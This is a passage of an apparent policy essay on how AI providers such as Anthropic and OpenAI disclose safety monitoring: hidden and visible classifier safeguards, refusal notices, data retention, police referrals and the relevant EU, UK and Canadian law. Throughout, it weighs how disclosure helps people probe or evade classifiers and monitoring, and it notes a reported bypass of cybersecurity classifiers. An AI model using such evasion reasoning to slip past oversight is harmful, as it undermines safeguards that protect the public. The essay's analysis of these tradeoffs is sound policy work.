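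According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic announced late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new behaviour on 11 June.

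The restriction itself stayed in place, so the reversal addressed only some of the objections. Willison was glad that the hidden part had gone but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert praised the speed of the change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The revised description of the safeguard does not include a share of traffic, so the estimate of 0.03 per cent applies only to the hidden version. The visible version may well have affected more people.

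### Why a hidden safeguard could be narrower

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post for developers in which Anthropic explained its original choice. According to the post, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

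The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Misusers learn from a refusal that their attempt has failed. A provider that expects them to keep trying therefore has to flag more lawful users to catch the same misusers, as in the earlier threshold example. The provider has less need to do this if misusers can't tell whether they have been flagged.

Anthropic uses the same idea in its visible safeguards and calls it a safety margin. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made the margin for Fable 5 larger than in any earlier release.

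Later in June, an attack prompted Anthropic to widen a visible safeguard. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models for all users. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, and access returned on 1 July. The new classifier also flagged lawful programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, even though the gap it closed had, by Anthropic's own account, exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws.

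This supports the direction of Anthropic's claim but doesn't show how large the effect was. Anthropic did not publish false positive rates for the hidden and visible versions of the frontier development safeguard, so nobody outside the company can tell how many users avoided being wrongly flagged because the safeguard was hidden.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) offers a similar defence of the hidden version. A slightly degraded answer is a much less clear signal than a refusal, so an attacker has more trouble learning from it. But the essay also raises the question of why, if concealment is more robust, Anthropic did not use it for cybersecurity and biology too, where misuse seems more serious.

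One answer is that a weakened reply still gives the user some help. A rival laboratory that gets a mediocre design for its training system loses time, and that may be all Anthropic wanted. Someone planning a biological attack might find even a mediocre reply useful, so it is safer to keep the more capable model from answering at all. A doctor flagged by mistake could also harm a patient by relying on a reply that the provider had secretly made worse. Hidden weakening therefore suits cases where partial help does little damage. But in those cases it is also harder to argue that the harm from evasion outweighs the benefit of disclosure to other users, which is a premise of the argument for silence.

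It is also unclear whom the safeguard would have deceived. One commenter on the essay argued that a well-resourced Chinese laboratory would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers and treat them as refusals, so the concealment would work only on ordinary people. The commenter compared it with hidden restrictions on social media accounts. Another replied that a laboratory that had never seen Fable 5's full-strength work on AI research might struggle to spot the difference. Neither had evidence, and the safeguard was in use too briefly to provide any. Still, the competitors it was aimed at had the most to gain from detecting it, and an academic with a small budget had much less chance of checking.

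### What the notice is worth to lawful users

The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to a less capable model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. The mistake was ridiculous, but it was easy to see and report. If a hidden safeguard had made a similar mistake, the writer would have received a slightly disappointing answer and probably blamed the model.

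The essay on silent safeguards mainly objects, on practical grounds, that users can't report a false positive they don't know about. If the safeguard had stayed hidden, Anthropic would have lost information about its errors and some of the pressure to fix them. The safeguard could also have grown to cover more kinds of work without anyone outside Anthropic noticing, since users who saw a decline would not have known its cause. Anthropic could still have had staff or software check a sample of the flagged requests, but they would have had to guess what each user was trying to do.

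After the reversal, a reader of the essay described asking Fable 5 to examine and try to fix some possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine learning paper, when the system fell back to Opus 4.8. The work was good, and the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice. Checking a published proof is very different from building a competitor to Claude, so this looks like one of the extra false positives that Anthropic had warned about. It also suggests that users can't be relied on to notice a weaker model from the quality of its answers.

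If a notice reliably appears whenever a safeguard is applied, users who don't see one can be confident that they are getting the model they chose. The hidden safeguard took that assurance away from everyone, including people whose requests it never affected. How much suspicion was reasonable depended on how often the safeguard affected a user's requests. Suppose that 5 per cent of Fable 5's answers were poor for ordinary reasons. Out of 10,000 answers to average users, about 500 would be poor anyway and the safeguard would weaken three, so the chance that a given poor answer had been deliberately weakened would be below 1 per cent. For an organisation with 3 per cent of its requests affected, as in the calculation above, the safeguard would weaken 300 out of 10,000 answers and 485 of the others would be poor, so nearly two in five of its poor answers would have been deliberately weakened.

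People working on AI could not tell which group they were in. The essay's author talked to many friends who research AI safety, much of which involves training language models or studying their internals. Almost none could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5. These were informal conversations among friends on a single day of public anger, and the friends might have relaxed after a month. Still, their reluctance was a chilling effect on lawful work that Anthropic presumably wanted to encourage.

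Anthropic had published the prohibited use, the fact of the restriction, its estimated reach and even the technical methods in the system card. This was general notice and rule disclosure, with some method disclosure. It withheld only individual notice. A competitor's engineers were likely to study the system card closely, but a student who ran into the safeguard might not know the card existed. Those who read it learned that some answers were deliberately worse, but not which ones.

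Even so, publishing the policy allowed people to object to it. If Anthropic had also left it out of the system card, users would have kept trusting the model until someone discovered the weakening, perhaps months later. Goldman recalls that earlier in 2026, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Anthropic's coding tool made it perform worse. With Fable 5, they could cite the company's own description, and they got the policy changed in about a day and a half.

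### Notices, reasons and a charge for refusals

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what users of Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, are now told. Users see a notice when the model switches, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. They can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they choose whether to edit the message or send it to a less capable model. They can also report a mistake. On the API, the model switches automatically only if the developer sets that up, and the refusal includes a category.

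Frontier development is now on the public list of topics that may cause a fallback, along with offensive cybersecurity, biology and distillation. The list is fairly specific and mentions software for "certain non-standard chips", which fits the national security reason Anthropic gave in June. It does not include thresholds or the wording that triggers a flag. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user may therefore get a notice because of a sentence in someone else's document and have to guess which sentence caused it.

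Anthropic charges for some refusals to make probing more expensive, with the stated aim of disrupting coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A business that pays by the amount of text it sends pays for a request even if the biology, distillation or frontier development classifier blocks it before the model writes anything. Anthropic applies the charge in these areas because they had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It does not charge for requests that its other classifiers block before the reply begins. If a classifier interrupts a reply partway through, the customer pays for the text up to that point.

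The charge for a blocked request is modest. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens. A blocked request of 1,000 tokens, about a page or two of text, therefore costs one cent, and 10,000 such requests cost $100. That might discourage a hobbyist but is unlikely to discourage a government. A lawful customer who submits a large body of code with every request could pay much more for each request blocked by mistake, since a blocked request of 200,000 tokens costs $2. Whether the charge is fair therefore depends on the false positive rates, which Anthropic has ranked but not published.

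The ranking is relevant to the June dispute over the frontier development safeguard, which Anthropic had hidden because it could not quickly build a visible one that was both robust and precise. Within three months, the visible version was among the company's classifiers with the fewest false positives. The tradeoff between visibility and precision was real at launch, but it was partly due to a lack of time, and Anthropic could have delayed either the safeguard or the model.

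On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new version of the biology classifier that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing. The company said it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate people, because otherwise it would have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. It had since rewritten the rules that teach the classifier what to allow, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to an Opus model.

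The visible notices may not have been the main reason for this improvement. Anthropic says that users' reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow the safeguards, but its account of the August update gives more prominence to experts. The notices did make the problem embarrassing, and they let users confirm that it had become smaller.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards in its coding tool intervened about 60 per cent less often per session with Fable 5.1, which was released by early September. Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software, a task Fable 5 had to leave to Opus. Fable 5.1 is still not allowed to write programs that exploit those flaws. A drop in interventions can therefore mean that the classifier makes fewer mistakes or that the provider permits more, and users can tell which only if the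 provider publishes its rules.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

Before Fable 5, some businesses used Claude under "zero data retention", meaning that Anthropic did not keep their prompts or Claude's replies. From 9 June, Anthropic required them to accept 30 days of storage to use Fable 5 or any other Mythos-class model. Ordinary subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

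Anthropic announced this rule, unlike the hidden safeguard, in the launch post and gave its reasons. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company needs stored conversations to detect attacks, espionage and extortion campaigns spread over many requests. According to the page, no employee can read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may do so in controlled cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

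Someone planning misuse could learn from this that Anthropic compares requests over weeks. That helps them somewhat, but it also warns them that splitting up a project may not hide it. The published page does not disclose which patterns the classifiers look for.

The customers who objected were lawful businesses. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms found it hard to use the models under rules that restrict who may hold their data, and that Microsoft limited its employees' use. After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's software checks them for signs of serious misuse. Flags go to the customer's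 staff, and Anthropic's employees don't need to read anything. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the newer Fable 5.2 under the 30-day rule too, unless the company expressly authorises an exception.

Sending flags to the customer makes sense when a criminal has stolen an employee's password, because the business is then a victim and wants to know. But if the business itself is responsible for the misuse, the warning goes to the people the monitoring is meant to catch. Anthropic limits the arrangement to eligible customers, so the arrangement's safety depends largely on how well Anthropic chooses them.

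## ChatGPT: disclosing human review and reports to the police

The most serious thing a provider can do with a flagged conversation is pass it to the police. OpenAI described how it does this in a paragraph about users who plan to hurt someone else, in its blog post *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). Most of the post covered how ChatGPT responds to people in mental or emotional distress, including crisis hotlines and planned parental controls.

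According to that paragraph, OpenAI sends such users' conversations to a small team of reviewers who can ban accounts. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company may refer the case to the police. OpenAI added that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

This was general notice and rule disclosure. Users learned that staff might read their conversations and roughly what could lead to a report to the police, but not which signals or thresholds would send a conversation to reviewers. OpenAI revealed more about ChatGPT's other safeguards in the same post, admitting that the model's safety training could weaken over a long conversation and that harmful content sometimes got through because a classifier underestimated its severity. The first admission could be more useful to someone looking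 for harmful instructions than anything in the paragraph about the police.

Still, even general notice could help people who are planning violence evade detection. Unlike someone who wants a chatbot to design a weapon, someone who plans to shoot people doesn't need to tell a chatbot about it. They can stop mentioning the plan, lose almost nothing by doing so, and carry on with it.

For self-harm, disclosing the rule may make people safer. A suicidal person who fears a police visit has a reason to keep quiet, and if they do, ChatGPT cannot direct them to help. Knowing that OpenAI does not refer such cases to the police removes that reason, although the word "currently" weakened the assurance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) later announced another option for adults, who can nominate a friend, relative or carer. The company may notify that person if its software and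 trained reviewers find signs that the user is in trouble. Users who sign up know about the monitoring and have chosen who may be notified.

The public reacted angrily in August 2025, partly because of where the disclosure appeared. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* described it as "buried" in a lengthy post and collected objections. Some people pointed out that armed police often make a mental health crisis worse. Others expected governments to press for more surveillance. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes for work. The policy was also hard to reconcile with what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called for, which was that ChatGPT conversations have the kind of privacy people have with a therapist or lawyer. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free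 speech group, thought critics had themselves prompted the policy by blaming OpenAI for what unwell users did.

Al-Sibai also raised the risk that disclosure could enable swatting, in which a person makes a false report so that armed police raid someone else's home. Anyone who knows that threats to ChatGPT can lead to a police visit could pose as the person they want to target and type threats. OpenAI did not answer Al-Sibai's questions about how it guards against this or how it works out where a user is.

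Most of the critics objected to the practice itself, and the post gave them their first clear description of it. The article draws on reactions posted online, so it can't show how common these views were or whether anyone stopped using ChatGPT.

### The Tumbler Ridge ban

Two months before the post, OpenAI decided a case that later discredited its standard. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the company's systems for detecting misuse, including furthering violence, flagged a user's account. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the 18-year-old user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself.

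OpenAI told the police about the account only after the killings. It explained that in June it had not found "credible or imminent planning" of real violence. Canadian ministers summoned the company to Ottawa and were disappointed by the meeting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* describes a later letter from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, in which she disclosed that the shooter had also used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for recognising people who return after a ban for violence, but the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

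A ban is a form of individual notice, whatever message comes with it, because a user who loses an account after writing about violence can work out that the company has noticed. In its April 2026 account of its safety work, OpenAI wrote that most bans for violence happen directly between the company and the user, "making clear they have crossed a line". If weeks then pass without a visit from the police, the user can also guess that the company did not report them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI warned a possibly dangerous person by banning them, but decided not to alert the police.

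OpenAI could have concealed the detection only by leaving the account open. It could have kept watching the user or reported them secretly, as banks do with suspicious payments. But it would also have kept serving someone it suspected of planning violence, and a secret report would have given an innocent user no chance to explain. A ban together with a report would have revealed the detection to the user but also allowed the police to act, though nobody can know whether they would have prevented the killings.

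The user evaded the ban by using a second account, but she didn't need to know anything about how OpenAI's detection worked to do so. Anyone whose account stops working can try to open another, and a company cannot hide a ban from the person it has banned. The failure O'Leary described was in enforcement, because OpenAI meant to keep banned users out and did not recognise this one.

The case would support the argument for silence if the user had learned from the ban to write differently. She might have avoided the subject of violence in her second account because she knew it had led to the ban on her first. She might equally have written about violence as before without the classifiers detecting it, or used the account for ordinary things, which would have left little to detect. O'Leary's letter, as Global News reports it, doesn't show which of these happened. It also doesn't say when the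 user opened the second account, which could have been before or after the August post.

Disclosing how OpenAI recognises returning users would help banned users evade detection more than disclosing the ban would. If the company compared phone numbers, for example, a banned user who knew this would get a new number. OpenAI's April account mentions "steps to detect and stop the opening of new accounts" without describing them. Keeping the method secret does little harm to lawful users, except those the system wrongly links to someone else's ban.

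### From an imminent threat to flexible criteria

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had changed its standard for police referrals "several months ago". The new criteria recognized that a user might be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect but got no answer. If it came after the August post, users were subject for some months to a broader standard than the one the post described.

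OpenAI put the new standard on its own website in April 2026. In the August post, the company had said it "may" refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police, whereas in the April one it says it notifies them when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI calls the criteria flexible, repeats the point about target, means and timing, and adds that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. It also lists its detection tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises files the company already knows about.

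The list of tools helps an evader very little, because knowing that a blocklist exists does not reveal what is on it. The referral criteria matter more, because a checklist would be easy to evade. If reviewers had to find a target, a weapon and a date before they could call the police, someone planning an attack could discuss the first two freely and leave out the date, without making the attack any harder to carry out. OpenAI has said that such an omission won't protect them, so this disclosure makes evasion less attractive.

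The flexibility has drawbacks for lawful users. The aggrieved man who asks a chatbot where his former colleague parks has named a possible target but no weapon or time, so under a checklist he could be fairly sure that nobody would call the police. Under flexible criteria, the decision depends on how a reviewer reads the whole conversation, and two reviewers might read it differently. If he is writing a thriller, he can't tell from OpenAI's description whether to expect a visit from the police. A broader standard will also tend to get more people like him reported to the police, a much worse consequence of a false positive than a blocked reply.

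In October 2026, OpenAI announced a quicker response. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to automatically end a chat that shows signs of someone fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Ending the chat could interrupt a dangerous train of thought, but the user also learns immediately that the system has reacted. Someone probing the system could test which wordings end the chat, at least until OpenAI paused the account. A ban after human review is much less useful for testing wordings, because it takes longer and the user loses the account each time.

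Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, if they have linked their own account to it. This gives an adult a chance to act even if OpenAI hasn't decided that the case is serious enough to report to the police.

### The Florida arrest

In early October 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman over messages she had sent to Claude. She had allegedly told the chatbot that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the police. The woman faces a felony charge for making a written threat. The sheriff said she had admitted to using Claude like a "diary".

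Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, adds that she first threatened the office at 5:10 on a Saturday morning and wrote about 20 hours later that she had a new gun. He compares her case with one in San Francisco in August. On a Friday afternoon, a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic banned him and notified the police the following Tuesday morning. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

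Anthropic had told users in general terms, on its public pages, about flagging and human review. Brinsa accepts that Anthropic may have been right to call the police in both cases. He objects that its policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or by what standard. OpenAI had published a standard, though a flexible one. Claude users had less information about how Anthropic would treat a dark joke.

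Wilkins infers from the diary remark that the woman did not know Anthropic's employees could read her messages. She may instead have known and forgotten, or not cared. Either way, public notice of the monitoring did not stop her from writing the messages that led to her arrest. The case is weak evidence against the premise that people intent on harm read what the provider discloses. It is a single arrest, and people who read the notice and kept their plans to themselves would not appear in a news story about a chatbot reporting someone.

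OpenAI's own figures are stronger evidence. Constantin reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. By then, the August 2025 post was a year old and the Tumbler Ridge case had been in the news for months, yet users were still writing things that reviewers thought the police should see. Disclosure had not made this kind of monitoring useless, though nobody can tell how many referrals OpenAI would have made if it had not disclosed the practice.

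More people may learn about this monitoring from news of arrests than from any policy page. Wilkins's article carries the advice "Watch what you tell Claude" under its headline. Readers who plan violence might follow that advice, as might readers who only want to vent.

### What OpenAI counts

The figure of 200 referrals came from a blog post in October 2026. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, where the company regularly publishes totals, does not include a count of referrals. For January to June 2026, it gives totals for three kinds of government request for user data and for the company's child abuse reports to NCMEC. It also links to an election plan for Brazil and to the yearly reports required by the EU's Digital Services Act.

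OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* covers the previous half-year and also records how often the company handed over data.

| Type of government request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data other than content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

All three types of request nearly doubled or grew by more. These totals only count requests from governments to OpenAI, so they leave out cases where OpenAI contacts the police about a violent user. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in three months, whereas governments had asked it for content 146 times in the preceding six months. The company now seems to go to the police on its own initiative more often than governments ask it for people's conversations.

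The number of referrals is also hard to interpret without knowing their outcomes. If the police found a real danger in 180 of 200 cases, OpenAI's reviewers are very accurate and may be missing people just below the threshold for referral. If the police found a danger in only 20, OpenAI reported 180 people who posed no threat. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a blog's summary of the October post, notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or place, no figure for an earlier quarter and no count of banned accounts. Without an earlier figure, outsiders can't tell how much the flexible criteria increased the number of reports.

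Other companies' figures can't replace the missing ones, because each company chooses what to count. Anthropic's totals for bans and appeals give a rough idea of its mistakes, but OpenAI's main page has no equivalent. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show which service is more likely to ban or report a lawful user.

OpenAI has promised to publish more information in a Community Safety Report. The first report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. According to Bot Mutiny, it will explain how the company trains its systems to detect and respond to threats, and will include "relevant data" and anonymised examples.

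OpenAI could safely publish the total number of referrals to police. Someone planning an attack couldn't use it to work out the odds of being reported, because nobody knows how many other planners escaped notice. Publishing examples would need more care, but it could solve much of the problem with a flexible standard. A few cases that OpenAI clearly had to report, and a few that it clearly did not, would give a novelist or an angry ex-employee a fair idea of where they stand. Borderline cases would be the most informative, both for lawful users and for anyone trying to stay just below the threshold for reporting, so OpenAI would have reason to leave them out.

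### Canada's debate about a common threshold

After Tumbler Ridge, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, argued that AI companies could not be trusted to set their own thresholds for reporting. He wanted a national minimum for all of them. Canada's privacy law did not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police, and the government introduced a bill on police access to data in March 2026 that did not add such a duty.

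Philippe Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, was more cautious. Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians’ privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) quotes him as saying that Canada must protect people from imminent harm in a way that also protects privacy and includes "appropriate thresholds". He did not suggest what those thresholds should be, and his office could not have enforced them. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, pointed out that the commissioner can publish findings but cannot give orders or impose fines.

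Some people proposed reviving the Online Harms Act to regulate chatbots. The Act was a bill on social media that had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Geist, in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, objected that the bill had deliberately exempted private messages and, with a narrow exception for child abuse material, had not required companies to search for harmful content. He compared talking to a chatbot to sending an email or searching the web, since no audience sees the message. Looking for dangerous users would mean monitoring the kind of private exchange the bill had protected. Geist preferred a transparency law that would require companies to fully disclose their user safety policies and how they apply and enforce them.

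Geist's comparison with email is persuasive as an argument against ordering companies to monitor. But OpenAI was already scanning conversations and reporting some of them, though no law required it to. If a country left chatbots out of its online harms law, the company would still monitor conversations there, on terms it set itself. Geist's transparency law would let the public see those terms, but disclosure would not change a bad standard unless customers, journalists or legislators put pressure on the company.

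The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* recommended the approach that Geist opposed, in which an independent regulator would make chatbot companies assess risks, publish their plans for reducing them and be open about their safety protocols. Like Geist, it raised concerns about police reports, warning that a law built mainly around reporting would create privacy problems and neglect the design of the chatbots. Geist and the Centre agreed that disclosure was needed but disagreed about which law should require it and how much else that law should do.

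The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. According to the law firm Torys' summary, *Bill C-34* (2026), large chatbot services would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content or behave harmfully, for example by encouraging suicide. They would also need emergency measures for crises and a published digital safety plan. Fines could reach $20 million or 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

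The bill does not require companies to report users to the police. Geist (2026) noted that the government had resisted pressure for such a duty, which he believed would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users. A company could still use its digital safety plan to explain when it contacts the police. How much this would help people evade monitoring depends on the kind of threshold the company published. Users can learn what to expect from a standard written in words, like the one OpenAI has published. Publishing the score at which a classifier sends a conversation to human review would be much more useful to someone probing the system than to most users.

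A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would enforce the law. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* reports that the Commission could issue guidance on when services should contact the police. Such guidance might bring companies closer to the common threshold that Eby wanted, without a legal duty to report.

Civil liberties advocates doubt that the difference between guidance and a duty would matter much in practice. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague rules and large penalties could lead companies to report false positives as a precaution. The incentive is plausible, since a company that reports too little risks a fine and a scandal, while reporting too much mostly harms the people wrongly reported. Publishing the number of referrals and their outcomes would make over-reporting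 visible, though it would not remove the incentive.

Much of the bill's effect depends on rules that don't exist yet. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the House of Commons heritage committee on 1 December that the bill was a strong foundation but left 50 key decisions for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reported on 5 December that the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so they can decide which ones pass. *Online harms bill would give new regulator power to slap massive fines* (Osman and Patriquin, 2026) reports that the Commission could take at least 18 months to set up. Even if Parliament passes the bill early in 2027, companies will probably decide for themselves what to tell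 Canadians about police referrals until at least mid-2028.

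## What the law makes providers tell users

Canada's bill would join laws that already determine part of what users learn about monitoring. Legislators wrote most of these laws to regulate other things, such as personal data, social media or misleading advertising, so they cover chatbots unevenly. Some contain an exception for security or crime prevention, while others require so little detail that an exception would protect almost nothing.

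### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly every company that handles personal data about people in the EU, including chatbot providers. When a company collects data directly from someone, as a provider does whenever a user types a message, Article 13 requires the company to tell that person "the purposes of the processing", its legal basis, how long it will keep the data and who will receive it. Article 12 requires this information to be concise, intelligible and easy to find.

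For safety monitoring, this means that providers must give users general notice. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists content monitoring among its purposes for using personal data. That is probably enough for Article 13, but users can easily miss the phrase, so it complies less well with Article 12. The duty to name recipients of the data is weaker for the police. The GDPR's definition of a recipient excludes public authorities that obtain data for a particular inquiry under the law, and it is unclear whether that exclusion applies when a provider contacts the police on its own initiative.

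Article 14 applies when a company gets a person's data from someone else. When the aggrieved man tells a chatbot about his former colleague, the provider gets data about a person who may never have used the service, and in principle it should tell the colleague. But Article 14 excuses a company if this would take disproportionate effort or "seriously impair the achievement of the objectives" of its work, and a provider can rarely identify everyone its users mention. Article 13, by contrast, lets a company stay silent only about things the person already knows.

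Article 15 lets people request a copy of their data. A flag on the man's account is data about him, so he could ask OpenAI whether it has flagged him. This is the closest the GDPR comes to individual notice. A fraudster can make the same request, but it would be a slow way to probe a classifier, because the company normally has a month to answer and can refuse excessive requests. The copy would not normally include the classifier's threshold either. "The rights and freedoms of others" also limit the right to a copy, which might protect the colleague if the file recorded his complaint.

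The GDPR requires companies to explain their methods only for certain automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Articles 13 and 15 require a company that makes such automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and courts have had to decide how much detail that means.

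Most steps in safety monitoring probably fall outside this rule. A single blocked reply is usually too minor to count, and OpenAI and Anthropic both describe human review before a report to the police. Bans are harder to classify. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, says human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated. That review must be more than a formality. According to *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, that predates a 2025 reform, the reviewer should usually step in after the automated decision and consider its actual outcome.

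An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, since replaced, stated that the company made no solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take more than 650 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week, so software probably makes many of these decisions alone. The old statement could still be accurate if losing a chatbot account is not a significant effect, but that is easier to argue for a new user than for a programmer whose income depends on Claude.

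The exception for crime is in Article 23, which allows EU or national law to restrict these rights where necessary and proportionate for "the prevention, investigation, detection or prosecution of criminal offences". A company cannot invoke Article 23 directly and has to rely on a law that uses it. In the UK, whose data protection law derives from the GDPR, the Data Protection Act 2018 lifts several transparency duties to the extent that they would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. The rules that stop banks from telling customers about suspicious activity reports also restrict what people can find out about their own data.

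Under a provision like the UK's, a provider would have to connect the harm to the specific information it wanted to withhold. It could plausibly do this for a threshold or a message to someone the police were investigating, but it would struggle to do so for the existence of monitoring, which the large providers have already announced.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates "intermediary services", which carry or store information that their users provide. Article 14(1) requires these services to list their restrictions on users' content in their terms, along with the "policies, procedures, measures and tools used for the purpose of content moderation". The terms must be in plain language and cover algorithmic decisions and human review. The article therefore requires rule disclosure and general notice but only limited method disclosure, since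 a company can name a tool without explaining how it works.

Article 15 requires companies to report aggregate figures at least once a year. A company must count its moderation measures by type of violation and by detection method, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of its automated tools. The smallest companies are exempt. Neither article contains an exception for security. An overall error rate would be of little help to someone trying to evade detection. Article 17 separately covers the reasons a company gives to each affected user.

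Chatbots fit the Digital Services Act awkwardly because they write their own replies instead of passing on what other people wrote. The European Commission settled the question for ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 by designating it a very large online search engine, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* explains that ChatGPT can search the web when it answers, which makes it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission added that the Act's general duties for search engines already applied to ChatGPT.

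The same reasoning seems to apply to other chatbots that search the web, including Claude. The extra duties that come with designation begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI has until about the end of December 2026 to comply. It must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

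These extra duties have a security exception. Under Article 42(5), a designated company may remove information from its published risk assessments and audits if publication might "cause significant vulnerabilities for the security of its service" or undermine public security. It must then send the complete versions to the regulators and explain the removals. OpenAI could therefore leave a weakness in its classifiers out of a public audit, but it would still have to disclose the weakness to the Commission.

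Reports required by Article 15 are already public. OpenAI's report for 2025 uses a common EU format that companies first used in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how the company counted its actions, and two of its choices limit what outsiders can learn. OpenAI puts warnings in the same category as suspensions, so a rise in that category might mean that more people lost access or only that more people received a warning. It also counts every action separately, so a single message that leads to both a removal and a closed account adds two to the total. The letter describes OpenAI's automated tools in two general sentences, and the data are in separate templates.

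### Explaining "how it works" in the UK

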